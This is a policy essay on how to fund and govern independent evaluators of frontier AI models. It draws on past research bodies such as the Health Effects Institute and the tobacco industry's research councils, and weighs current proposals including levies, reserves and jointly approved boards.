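The draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. In the example of the testing firm that finds a serious fault, staying silent carried a 2 percent chance of a $10 million loss, an expected cost of $200,000. If immunity removed half of that loss, the expected cost would fall to $100,000. Plaintiffs could still sue a firm that knowingly hid a fault, but they would have to prove that it knew. A merely careless firm would be protected. There is a case for some protection, since few evaluators could survive being sued for everything a frontier model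 might do, but full immunity for carelessness is a serious drawback.

Under the FRONTIER AI Act, the Commerce Department would license IVOs, and CAISI, which is part of the department, would develop the evaluation frameworks and standards. The IVOs would at least be separate organizations, unlike the evaluators under the executive order. But the department would have an interest in finding that the IVOs were doing well, because it would have licensed them and set the standards.

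Illinois and both federal proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues object that this focus benefits developers by drawing attention away from more common harms, such as a flawed system for screening job applicants. Their example is a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI in everyday use, so they would benefit from a wider remit. Catastrophic risks may well deserve priority, since nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. But a developer that helps write the threshold for government action also helps choose the questions evaluators ask, which is an early stage of agenda capture.

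### FrontierMath and the Coalition for Health AI

Doubts about who pays for AI tests predate all of these laws. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems on which existing models scored under 2 percent. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

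OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, though Epoch held some back for testing. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train its models on them. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said their contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about it.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it. OpenAI had used a different version and more computing power for its December result, which could explain the gap, and there is no proof that anyone cheated. Still, the secrecy damaged a good benchmark. If Epoch had named its sponsor from the start and kept all the solutions to itself, the same score would have caused much less suspicion. Many of the articles on mobile phone radiation had a similar fault.

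In medicine, the Coalition for Health AI brings together hospitals, universities and technology companies, and has promoted a network of laboratories to test AI products. The vendors decide whether the results are published. If the laboratories test ten products, four do badly, and only the successful vendors publish, a hospital will see six good reports and no bad ones, even if every report is accurate. The Health Effects Institute avoids this by publishing the reports itself.

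A vendor would be less willing to submit a product if it knew a failure would become public, and some private testing helps find faults early. These are good reasons to keep early tests separate from the final one, but weak reasons to let vendors withhold the final results.

### Partial steps toward shared funding

A few organizations have tried to make evaluators less dependent on a single developer. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and that October they announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists. The fund makes grants to independent researchers, including for new ways of evaluating models. Because the money comes from several funders, a researcher who embarrasses one company does not depend on that company alone for the next grant.

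The fund is small, with initial pledges below what the Health Effects Institute now receives in a year. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, managed it at first, but the forum took over in 2025, which put an industry body in charge of the grants. All the companies in the fund share an interest in avoiding some questions, such as whether any of them should be training larger models. Philanthropists might want to ask those questions, but they do not have equal power.

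The Youth AI Safety Institute, which also has industry backing, works on the risks that AI poses to children and teenagers. This work is useful because an audit for catastrophic risk would miss most of them. Companies face lawsuits and angry parents over these risks, so they have reason to want a respected body to say what counts as safe. Tobacco companies also wanted respected scientists on their side. This case will be different if the institute can publish a damaging result about a company that supports it and keep its budget.

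The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) addresses the lack of rules for auditors. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 to develop standards for auditing frontier models. AVERI doesn't audit models itself, so it avoids the executive order's problem of having the same body set the tests and judge the results, but it cannot make anyone adopt its standards.

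None of these arrangements is jointly governed, because none has sponsors from opposing sides who share the funding and agree on the board. CAISI and UK AISI each answer to one government. METR has its own board and donors, but it works at Anthropic by invitation. Accenture works for a client. The AI Safety Fund comes closest to joint funding, but its sponsors are mostly on the same side.

The accord brought officials and developers together with a shared list of tasks, which might be a start, but it created no common fund or board. The two sides' interests may also be too similar for such a board to work. Basu reports that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. A government with that aim shares some of the developers' reasons to hope for favorable evaluation results.

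Anthropic at least has several evaluators at once, which could supply a little of the missing rivalry. If Accenture praised safeguards that METR or a government agency had found inadequate, readers would notice. But Anthropic invited both METR and Accenture, and could decline to renew either arrangement.

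## What separated the trusted bodies from the captured ones

Most arrangements for testing frontier models are too new to have much of a track record, so the table compares the terms on which older bodies worked. The Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research share a row because both let cigarette makers approve some projects without scientific review. A dash means that published accounts are unclear on that point.

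| Body | Who funds it | Who appoints the board | Who selects the work | Who reviews it | Who controls the data | Who can stop publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | EPA and vehicle makers, usually half each | Both, by agreement | Research Committee | Separate Review Committee | Researchers, but the institute can see everything | Neither sponsor | Opponents quote its figures against each other |
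| British phone programme | Government and industry, about half each | – | Independent committee | The committee, then journals | – | Neither sponsor | 31 projects, with final reports online |
| Wireless Technology Research | Phone industry | – | Its own management | Outside board that could only advise | – | – | Closed with few studies published |
| Tobacco bodies | Cigarette makers | Cigarette makers | Scientists for some projects, executives or lawyers for others | Scientists, for some projects only | Companies, for the lawyers' projects | Companies, for the lawyers' projects | Closed under a legal settlement |
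| Social Science One | Foundations, with data from Facebook | Foundations and Facebook chose the co-chairs | Outside scholars, on a topic Facebook chose | Journals | Facebook | Neither Facebook nor the foundations | Data came late and left out half of US users |
| 2020 election study | Meta | No board | Outside academics, within Meta's limits | Journals | Meta | Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds | Rigorous papers, but a dispute over their meaning |
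| Gujarat audits, old rules | The factory | No board | The factory chose its auditor | No repeat tests | The auditor | The factory, by not filing | Many false passes |
| Gujarat audits, trial | Central pool | No board | Researchers assigned auditors at random | Engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the readings | The auditor and the colleges | The factory, by not filing | False passes fell by about 80% |

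Independent scientists chose some of the work at the tobacco bodies and all of the grants at Social Science One, so their involvement alone offers little protection against capture. Problems arose when a sponsor could bypass them or controlled the data they needed.

### Six ways to fail

Every study the Health Effects Institute funds goes through both of its committees, so work cannot bypass review there as it did at the Center for Indoor Air Research.

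When the party under study controls the data, outsiders may not notice that something is missing, as happened with the Facebook dataset at Social Science One. The Health Effects Institute guards against this with its right to see all the data behind a study.

Banks shopped for a lenient judge among the rating agencies before the financial crisis. Random assignment made this impossible in the Gujarat trial.

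A sponsor can also withdraw, as Congress did when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment. *Criteria for evaluating tobacco control research funding programs* (Cohen, Zeller and colleagues) recommends fixed terms, like the Health Effects Institute's five-year agreements, so that a sponsor cannot leave over one unwelcome result. Meta's irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board offers more protection.

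Voluntary pools are vulnerable because companies can withdraw. *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the National Academies' proceedings of the 2022 workshop where Greenbaum described his institute, reports that two institutions where Lisa Bero had worked tried to pool companies' research money. The companies pulled out, presumably because they would get neither recognition nor influence. A hospital that set up a similar fund kept its donors' names from the doctors until it had awarded the money, then revealed them and made the doctors write thank-you notes.

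Agenda capture was the purpose of the Center for Indoor Air Research from the start. UCSF's *Tobacco MoneyBrief* uses the term "distracting research" for good studies that make tobacco look less important by examining other causes of illness. No rule in the table reliably prevents agenda capture. The British phone programme probably came closest to preventing it, because an independent committee set the priorities for its core funding, but the sponsors had already chosen the subject.

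Delay can benefit an industry even when the research is honest. Wireless Technology Research and its predecessor ran for about six years, during which phone companies could tell worried customers that scientists were looking into their concerns. In the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), a chapter of the workshop proceedings, the public health professor David Michaels describes a publicity campaign for DuPont that held up rules on ozone-destroying chemicals for several years. The EPA avoided such a delay on fine particles by setting its limits in 1997, when the reanalysis had barely begun. But that was the EPA's decision, and the Health Effects Institute has no rule that could have stopped it from waiting.

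### Does joint funding explain the difference?

Sponsorship appears at first to separate the trusted bodies from the captured ones. The Health Effects Institute and the British phone programme each had government and industry sponsors, and both published results steadily. The two tobacco bodies and Wireless Technology Research depended on industry money and ended badly.

But these are only five bodies, and people know about them because something went conspicuously right or wrong. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* points out that outsiders can examine how cigarette makers shaped research only because millions of pages of internal documents became public. The comparison would miss a body that its sponsors steered quietly and nobody sued, as well as a jointly funded body that achieved nothing and closed. The theory does not help much either, because Guston and colleagues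 count a boundary organization as successful if it pleases the principals on both sides, even if it does so by avoiding hard questions.

The industries also had different amounts to lose. If the Health Effects Institute found that exhaust was harmful, carmakers could fit cleaner engines and go on selling cars. Cigarette makers had no comparable fix. Cohen and colleagues recount that 2008 guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty declared a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. Cohen and colleagues also knew of no case in which tobacco companies had given research money to a truly independent third party. Shared control may therefore be a result of lower stakes rather than the cause of better behavior. An industry that can withstand bad findings may be more willing to share control, and might have behaved better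 under other arrangements too.

Some cases come closer to separating the effect of the money from the effect of the rules. The two kinds of project at the Center for Indoor Air Research turned out differently, although the same companies paid for both. Facebook and the foundations jointly chose the leaders of Social Science One, which still went wrong because Facebook held the data. Critics of the Six Cities study wanted somebody outside to see the records, even though the study had federal funding and Harvard's name.

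Independent selection, separate review and access to data probably do more to make research accurate than split funding does. Joint governance seems to help by getting opponents to accept the people who do the checking. If the EPA alone had picked the reanalysis team, industry would probably have attacked the team instead of the data. But the Health Effects Institute has always had both joint governance and strict review, so we can't tell from its record how well it would have done with only one of them.

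Larger samples do not settle the matter. Among the 59 phone radiation experiments that Huss and colleagues reviewed, 10 of the 12 industry-funded studies reported no effect, compared with 5 of the 11 publicly funded studies and 4 of the 14 with mixed funding. These counts appear to favor mixed funding, but when Huss and colleagues counted only the results reported in abstracts, the odds ratio for industry funding moved from 0.11 to 0.29, with an interval from 0.05 to 1.59, so the difference could have been chance.

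Mixed public and industry funding can also leave critics unconvinced, even when strict rules govern it. Interphone, an international study of mobile phones and brain tumours, took public funds and money from two phone industry associations. A cancer charity passed on the industry's share under agreements that guaranteed the scientists' independence, and *Diagnostic radiological examinations and risk of intracranial tumours in adults* notes that the terms were public. The funders could learn the results no more than seven days before publication. *Mobile phones and head tumours* nevertheless contrasts Interphone with a rival group that took only public money, and points out that several Interphone researchers had separate funding from phone companies in their own countries. The agreements for the charity's money did not cover this separate funding.

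The general public may react badly to an industry sponsor whatever the rules are. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) ran three experiments on this. In one, they told 526 Americans about a planned study of trans fats and randomly varied who would carry it out, using all 15 combinations of Kellogg's, Purdue University, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Participants then rated how likely the partnership was to listen to other views, hide awkward findings or slant its work towards industry.

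Across the experiments, including a company made the partnership seem less fair, which made people less willing to treat its research as legitimate. The researchers had deliberately chosen a food company that people liked, so a less popular one might have had a larger effect. But participants knew only who the partners were, not how they would choose or check the work. Joint funding may therefore put off people who see only a list of sponsors, even if it reassures opponents who have studied the rules.

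### The case against any industry money

Some critics think that no rules can make industry money safe. Bero, who studied the tobacco bodies with Barnes, presented much of the evidence for this view at the workshop. She described four points at which a sponsor can bias research: the choice of question, the methods, the conduct of the study and the publication of results. The workshop proceedings record what speakers said and are not findings of the National Academies.

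According to the National Academies proceedings, Bero reported that company-sponsored drug trials more often find that the drug works, yet score no worse than other trials on the usual checks for bias. A reviewer who examines only the methods will therefore miss much of the problem, including results that are never published. Seven of 19 company-sponsored trials of gabapentin for nerve pain went unpublished. Another speaker described a University of California, San Francisco, study that found a generic thyroid drug equivalent to the branded one. The paper missed its planned publication because the contract gave the sponsor the final say, though it was eventually published.

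The critics' most serious charge is that industry influences research agendas. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarizes a review of 36 articles, led by Alice Fabbri with Bero as a co-author. Nineteen of the articles showed that companies favour research on things they can sell. Food companies, for instance, fund studies of single nutrients, which they can add to a product, more than studies of whole diets. Seven more articles used internal documents to show companies trying to reshape entire fields. In a separate review of food company research, drawn mostly from disclosures by Coca-Cola and a Mars research centre, over 40 percent of the studies concerned physical activity.

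Cohen and colleagues argue that a sponsor can steer researchers without giving orders or attaching conditions to its money, because they may feel obliged to the sponsor, know what it cares about and hope for another grant.

Gary Ruskin, who runs the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, told the workshop that a body like the Health Effects Institute would be a "nonstarter" for food and chemicals. According to the National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023), his reason was that Coca-Cola and other food companies had promoted public-private partnerships as part of a strategy to limit what governments could do. On this view, a partnership helps the industry simply by existing. His group's account, *National Academies report examines sponsor influence on health research*, adds that sponsors can influence who leads the research.

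Michaels is as critical of industry science as anyone, but he held up the Health Effects Institute as a good example of balancing biases and argued that polluters should pay for research without controlling it. Greenbaum, who had an obvious interest in the question, added that public funding for environmental health research had fallen. If scientists refuse all industry money, some studies will not happen, and companies will keep funding others with no opponent involved.

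The evidence on agendas is also less conclusive than the critics suggest. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies found that working with industry skews academic research, while others found no significant skew. Both groups of studies relied on surveys, interviews or case studies, and researchers may not notice what influences them. Most of Fabbri's examples concern companies that chose the topics themselves, which is not how a jointly governed body works.

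This does not fully answer the critics, since joint governance does not rule out agenda capture. A compulsory levy would come closer. Cohen and colleagues compared four ways to use tobacco money for research: a special tax or licence fee, a court order, voluntary gifts through an independent body, and direct gifts to universities. The tax and the court order scored best on independence, because the companies could neither withhold the money nor take credit for it, but they were the hardest to bring about. Direct gifts were the easiest and the least acceptable. Even a tax has risks, since legislators might give the industry seats on the panel to get the law passed. Cohen and colleagues praise the Health Effects Institute as a model for voluntary gifts through an independent body, but one of the seven authors worked there.

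For every option, Cohen and colleagues wanted a respected outside group to review the programme regularly, perhaps every five years, and to have some authority over it. The National Academy of Sciences' 1993 review of the Health Effects Institute partly filled this role.

Disclosure is the most common remedy, but a much weaker one. Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest at Cornell University, told the workshop that readers ignore disclosures or discount the advice erratically, because they cannot tell how much bias to allow for. A busy reader may even take a disclosure as a sign of expertise and trust the author more. Glantz (2023), in *National Academies of Science Engineering and Medicine publishes informative report*, complained that the proceedings left open how regulators should weigh the studies that companies submit to them.

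The International Agency for Research on Cancer lets experts with conflicts of interest attend its meetings and answer questions, but they may not draft the text that interprets cancer data or help reach the conclusions. Companies have tried to get around such rules. Vincent Cogliano, who used to work at the agency, recalled a letter that offered to hide a scientist's fee in travel expenses so that there would be nothing to declare.

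### How strong the evidence is for each rule

The rules below are listed from best tested to least tested. A rule low on the list may still be important. Access to confidential records, for example, may matter more than any other rule, but it would be very hard to test in a randomized experiment.

1. Assign the judge, pay from a central pool and repeat some of the tests. The evidence is experimental, from Gujarat, but it covers these measures only as a package.
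2. Send every project through independent scientists. The evidence is comparative, from the two kinds of project at the Center for Indoor Air Research.
3. Share the funding between opposed sponsors. The evidence is comparative but weak, since the two phone programmes differed in several ways and the 59 experiments leave wide margins of error.
4. Give reviewers the original records. The evidence is a single case, the Six Cities and American Cancer Society reanalysis.
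5. Keep the reviewers separate from the people who chose and supervised the study. The evidence comes from the Health Effects Institute alone, and its reviewers missed the software error in the 90-city study.
6. Have outsiders review the agenda. The evidence is the institute's response to the 1993 review.
7. Commit the money for years in advance. The evidence is again the institute, and it is mixed, because five-year grants gave it some stability but did not stop the EPA from shrinking the latest one.

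## Governing and funding a joint evaluator for frontier models

The Health Effects Institute began as a bargain between the EPA and carmakers whose vehicles the agency could ban. A joint evaluator for AI would need a similar bargain, but developers currently have little reason to agree to one.

### Finding opposed sponsors

Developers are the obvious sponsors on one side. A group of six, for example Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, would cover most American frontier models. On the other side, CAISI is the nearest equivalent to the EPA. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already done. But The Next Web points out that the arrangement is voluntary, has no basis in statute and gives the government no power to block a release. Developers can ignore CAISI's doubts, so they have little reason to pay for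 evidence that would resolve them.

Developers may have more reason to fund a joint evaluator in Illinois, which will require yearly audits from 2028. If the state accepted the evaluator's reports as audits, developers could use them to meet that requirement. But the law requires auditors to be "financially independent", which might exclude a body that took half its money from six developers, unless Illinois decided that pooled money was independent enough.

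Buyers of AI could be a third sponsor. A hospital or an insurer loses money when a model fails, so it may be more eager to find faults than a government that hopes its national industry will win. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies that use AI pay into an evaluation fund as the market grows and receive findings about their own systems in return. Cloud companies that resell models would have to count as developers, no matter how many models they also buy.

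### The board and its committees

The EPA Administrator and the vehicle industry must agree on the Health Effects Institute's board. For an AI evaluator, the director of CAISI could approve the board for the government, but six rival developers would have to act for the industry. If each had a veto, any one of them could block a scientist who had criticized it, so requiring only four of the six to agree would be safer. The sponsors would also need a way to break a deadlock, because a sponsor that wanted a weak evaluator could reject every candidate. If they still disagreed after a few months, an outside body such as the National Academies could choose from both sides' lists.

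The first board matters most. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, draws on political science to argue that founders build their preferences into an institution's rules, and that these preferences persist even if the institution is later declared independent.

The Health Effects Institute keeps current employees of its sponsors off the board. An AI evaluator would need a stricter rule, because a former employee of an AI company may own shares worth many years' salary. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists such shareholdings among several threats to evaluators' independence, since people who leave AI companies often cannot sell their shares for some time. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that nobody may evaluate a company in which they or their close family hold shares.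 Board members would oversee tests of every developer, so they should not own shares in any of them. The board should also exclude government officials whose job is to buy AI or promote the industry.

The board would then appoint two committees, and the sponsors would have no veto. One committee would choose the questions and the teams to answer them, and the other would judge the finished evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar committee for assigning evaluators, with fixed terms and rules on recusal. A company can comment on the technical parts of a request for proposals and object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks the right skills, but it has no vote. A joint evaluator could adopt these rules unchanged.

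### A say for outsiders

Most people whom AI might harm, such as job applicants rejected by a faulty screening system, are neither developers nor officials. The Health Effects Institute consults campaign groups about its five-year plan but does not let them approve its board. An AI evaluator could give consumer and labour groups a board seat without asking them to pay, though the other members could always outvote them. Setting aside a tenth of the budget for questions that such groups propose might give them more influence.

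Other governments also have a claim to take part, since their citizens use the same American models. But taking part may give them less capacity to evaluate models than it seems to. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself. Kenya's researchers were credited as co-authors, but that does not mean they could have repeated the test or chosen a different one.

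Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computers, funding or model access behind it had partial independence at most. A foreign government that joined the evaluator would therefore need a vote on priorities and the right to run tests, as well as a chance to contribute data. Negotiating this would be slow, and the US government might refuse to share results about weapons or hacking. A separate programme with its own funders, like the one the Health Effects Institute runs in Asia and Africa, would be easier to start.

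### Published proposals

Kalkar and colleagues have published the most detailed plan for paying AI evaluators. A law would make companies pay into a pooled fund in advance, on a sliding scale. An oversight body, which need not be part of the government, would decide which organizations qualify as evaluators. A separately governed fund administrator within that body would collect the money, assign the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would earn their fee by finishing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more faults.

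The administrator would divide the money among five accounts. The first would pay for ordinary evaluations. The second would be a protected reserve for repeating tests, responding to incidents and retesting a system after a fix, and neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto its use. The others would cover shared methods and training, public reporting, and administration. The reserve is the best idea in the plan because someone who doubts a result usually has to persuade a sponsor to pay for a second test, and the sponsor may not want to know the result.

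Kalkar and colleagues cite the Health Effects Institute as a model for their plan, but adopt only part of it. They conclude from it that some public money can supplement industry's, and that funders must be kept away from project reviewers. They leave out the agreement between opponents about who sits on the board. Under their plan, companies would have no role in governing the fund, on the principle that those who pay for evaluations should not control them.

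This makes sense if payment is compulsory, because the companies don't have to consent. But developers could reject the findings as the work of people imposed on them, which carmakers cannot easily do with a board they helped to choose. The plan also has a publicly accountable body approve the fund's budget and fees, as the SEC does for the US audit board. In January 2026 the SEC named a new chair and three other new members to that five-member board. A fund overseen the same way would be better protected from company influence but exposed to influence from whoever holds office. If developers shared the power to approve the board, they could resist such a sweeping change.

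In Tech Policy Press, Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would rely on the companies' cooperation. Each company might give 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The top companies would each pay about $10 million to $50 million a year, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and would rotate them after a set period. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. A developer that rented its computers might report little capital spending and so pay very little.

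The proposed fund has no government sponsor, so its funders would not have opposing interests. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would convene the founders and supply the first money. The proposal cites the Meridian Institute's role at the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for independent management, but the forum took over that role in 2025. Companies could also stop paying, as happened when two universities tried to pool research money.

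Wallsten's plan replaces sponsors with an irrevocable endowment. He wants a research institution of about 14 scholars, costing about $12 million a year, which would require a $300 million endowment at a 4 percent annual spending rate. He argues from the record of existing bodies that government institutes change with the government, that bodies funded by industry, such as the Partnership on AI, drift towards consensus, and that a body with one funder depends on that funder's continued interest. But his scholars would study institutions and incentives, and he says they would not need access to any company's models. An evaluator would need that access, and an endowment cannot compel developers to provide it.

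| | Health Effects Institute | Kalkar and colleagues | Koivula and Tlaie | Wallsten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | EPA and vehicle makers | Companies | Companies, with some philanthropy | Funders of an endowment |
| Can they stop? | Yes, when an agreement ends | Not legally | Yes | No |
| Payers' role in governance | Both agree on the board | None | Advice | None after the founding |
| Main task | Research | Evaluation | Evaluation | Research |

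Other plans share the cost without testing models. Day One Project proposed ten AI research institutes, funded jointly by industry and the US government, with each institute receiving $10 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion in all. Stanford HAI proposed a research institute that the United States and its allies would fund and govern together, which would balance governments against one another but not against companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* proposes a foundation that would bring private money to the standards agency that houses CAISI. That money could pay for more testing, but it would support the government's work, and the government and its private funders would not check each other.

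### An illustrative budget

These invented figures show how the funding rules work. Suppose the government pays $30 million a year and six developers pay $5 million each, for a total of $60 million, and the government then halves its share.

| Illustrative case | Government | Industry | Total | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30m | $30m | $60m | 50% |
| Government halves its share | $15m | $30m | $45m | 67% |
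| The same, with a matching rule | $15m | $15m | $30m | 50% |
| The same, with a levy to fill the gap | $15m | $45m | $60m | 75% |
| Levy pays for everything | $0 | $60m | $60m | 100% |

If the government halves its contribution and there is no matching rule, the evaluator loses a quarter of its budget and industry pays two thirds of what is left. Critics could then call it an industry body, even if nothing else had changed. A matching rule keeps the split even by cutting industry's payments by the same amount, so the evaluator loses two dollars for every dollar the government withdraws, or half its budget in this case. The rule therefore protects the evaluator's reputation but lets either side do more damage to its budget by withdrawing money. If a single developer left, the total would fall from $60 million to $55 million without matching and to $50 million with it.

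A reserve of $60 million, one year's budget, would cover the shortfall from the government's cut for four years without a matching rule, or for two years with one. If the government left and the matching rule then stopped industry's payments as well, the reserve would last a year. That might be long enough to find another sponsor or outlast a hostile official. Building the reserve by saving a tenth of the budget each year would take ten years, so the founders would probably have to pay it in at the start. In mid-2025, the Health Effects Institute had only about $2.1 million that it could spend freely, or about two months' income. The sponsors should not control the reserve, since one of them could otherwise cut its payments and block the use of the reserve at the same time.

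A compulsory levy would change more, because developers could no longer threaten to leave. If the levy rose to fill the gap, the budget would stay at $60 million and each developer would pay $7.5 million. If it covered the whole budget, each would pay $10 million, which is at the bottom of the range that Koivula and Tlaie suggest. Companies would gain little influence from money they had to pay whatever the evaluator found, even though industry's share would look alarming. The power would move to whoever set the levy, and Congress could still repeal it.

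The safest combination is probably a levy, a reserve and a board that both sides must approve, regardless of how much each side pays. An even funding split would then matter less. At the Health Effects Institute, the even split helps persuade outsiders that neither side owns the institute, but the sponsors' control over the board comes from jointly approving its members.

### Few sponsors, and very rich ones

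The Health Effects Institute's budget would hardly change if one of the 19 vehicle and engine makers that fund it left. Six AI developers could coordinate more easily than 19 manufacturers, and if one left, the evaluator would lose access to that developer's models. The developers could also easily afford $5 million, which is less than 0.03 percent of even the smallest capital budget that Koivula and Tlaie mention.

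The developers could also outspend the evaluator. A joint body with $60 million a year would struggle to keep its best staff if Anthropic or Accenture tried to hire them for its own, much larger evaluation programme.

Because the six companies are fierce rivals, each has reason to want the others tested properly and would complain if the evaluator went easy on a competitor. This rivalry helps with questions about one company's safeguards but not with questions that all six would rather avoid, so the evaluator's agenda would still need protection.

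The developers could use their wealth to endow the evaluator. Producing $60 million a year at 4 percent would require $1.5 billion, or $250 million from each developer. An endowment would permanently end the threat of developers withdrawing their funding, but the evaluator might then answer to nobody. Wallsten admits that the RAND Corporation, his model for the new institution, had enormous influence over nuclear strategy without democratic oversight. Fixed five-year payments leave the public some chance to correct the evaluator if it goes wrong.

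### A government that buys and promotes AI

The EPA exists to limit pollution, whereas CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes helping American business. Other parts of the government buy the models that CAISI tests, and Wallsten quotes President Trump calling AI dominance "a national security imperative". A sponsor with these interests might press the evaluator to find American models safe, or to test only the dangers that worry the military.

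The government has already changed what its testers work on. CAISI said that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit the priorities of Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Wallsten writes that when the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, the commerce secretary called its earlier mission "censorship". New governments are entitled to change priorities, and security risks deserve testing, but these changes affected which questions the testers asked. They therefore count as agenda capture if they served the government's own stake in the industry.

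Recent history suggests that adding a second government may not solve this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the British institute's mandate changed twice in 15 months, narrowing from broad AI safety towards national security, and that the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments. The two governments narrowed their institutes' work within a few months of each other in 2025. Both also refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration that year, though Wallsten notes that they had opposite reasons.

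A public sponsor with different interests would be a better counterweight. States that must enforce their own AI laws could supply part of the government's half of the funding, and insurers part of industry's. The government's half could also come from a multi-year grant that did not go through the Commerce Department. These arrangements would not stop a determined president, but they would make it harder for one office to change the agenda. If every available public sponsor wants the same favorable findings as the developers, joint governance loses its main advantage, and a compulsory fund with independent trustees would be better.

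### A shortage of unconflicted experts

The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, according to research that Kalkar and colleagues cite. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 specialists at a workshop thought experts in fields such as biological weapons were scarce, and experts who also understood AI development even scarcer.

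A rule against anyone who had ever worked for a developer might leave the committees empty. Greenbaum faced the same problem with air pollution scientists and would exclude only people with a real and current conflict of interest. For AI, a former employee might become eligible after selling all shares and ending any consulting work. Koivula and Tlaie also worry about the opposite move, in which someone on the evaluator's staff hopes for a job at the company under test. Banning staff from taking such a job for a year or two would reduce the temptation, but it would make recruiting harder, and the evaluator might have to offer higher salaries.

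The two committees can have different members. Those who design a test of hacking ability must understand current models, but a statistician or an experienced drug trial reviewer could notice an unplanned change of method without having worked on AI. Developers' engineers could explain how a system works and leave before the committee reaches its conclusions, much as the International Agency for Research on Cancer treats experts with conflicts of interest.

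The supply of evaluators can also grow. Kalkar and colleagues would use part of the fund to train new evaluators and to test them, sometimes by hiding a simulated case among their ordinary work. They would also stop evaluators from selling advice to companies they evaluate, which removes one conflict of interest without reducing the number of evaluators. Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to become more common in other fields. But a body that opened next year would have to start with today's experts.

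### Shared views about which risks matter

An evaluator who owns no stock in any company may still hold the same assumptions as former colleagues. If everyone on a committee thinks that biological weapons are the main danger, they will choose tests to match, and conflict-of-interest forms will not reveal the problem. Kalkar and colleagues allow evaluators to have opinions but ask that those opinions not settle the findings in advance. They point out that forensic science had to build safeguards against bias in honest experts.

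The Health Effects Institute put two published sceptics on the panel that oversaw the Six Cities reanalysis. An AI committee could likewise include someone who thinks fears of catastrophe are exaggerated and someone who thinks developers play down those fears. This may be harder than it was for air pollution, where both camps agreed that the question was how many deaths particles caused. By contrast, Wallsten counts at least four meanings of "AI safety" among the communities that use the term.

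A divided committee might settle on whatever it can measure. Wallsten thinks most institutions drift this way, and argues that the national AI institutes, for example, test models because testing is measurable. A modest remedy would be to publish the questions the committee rejected, with its reasons. Outsiders could then see whether the committee had weighed a topic like teenage loneliness against biological weapons on the merits or had never considered it.

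### Antitrust law

Competitors who jointly fund an evaluator and discuss unreleased products with it may break antitrust law, or at least fear that they will. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", as Lawfare explains in its discussion of safety collaboration. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

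AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls it a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

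A joint evaluator does not need permission to delay model releases. If developers only pay for tests, and each decides alone whether to release its model, they have not agreed to limit what they sell. The antitrust risk would rise if they all promised to hold back any model that failed, or if the evaluator let one company learn another's plans. The evaluator would help limit this risk by following Kalkar and colleagues' principle that findings are "evidence, not verdicts", and by leaving any decision to block a model to a regulator.

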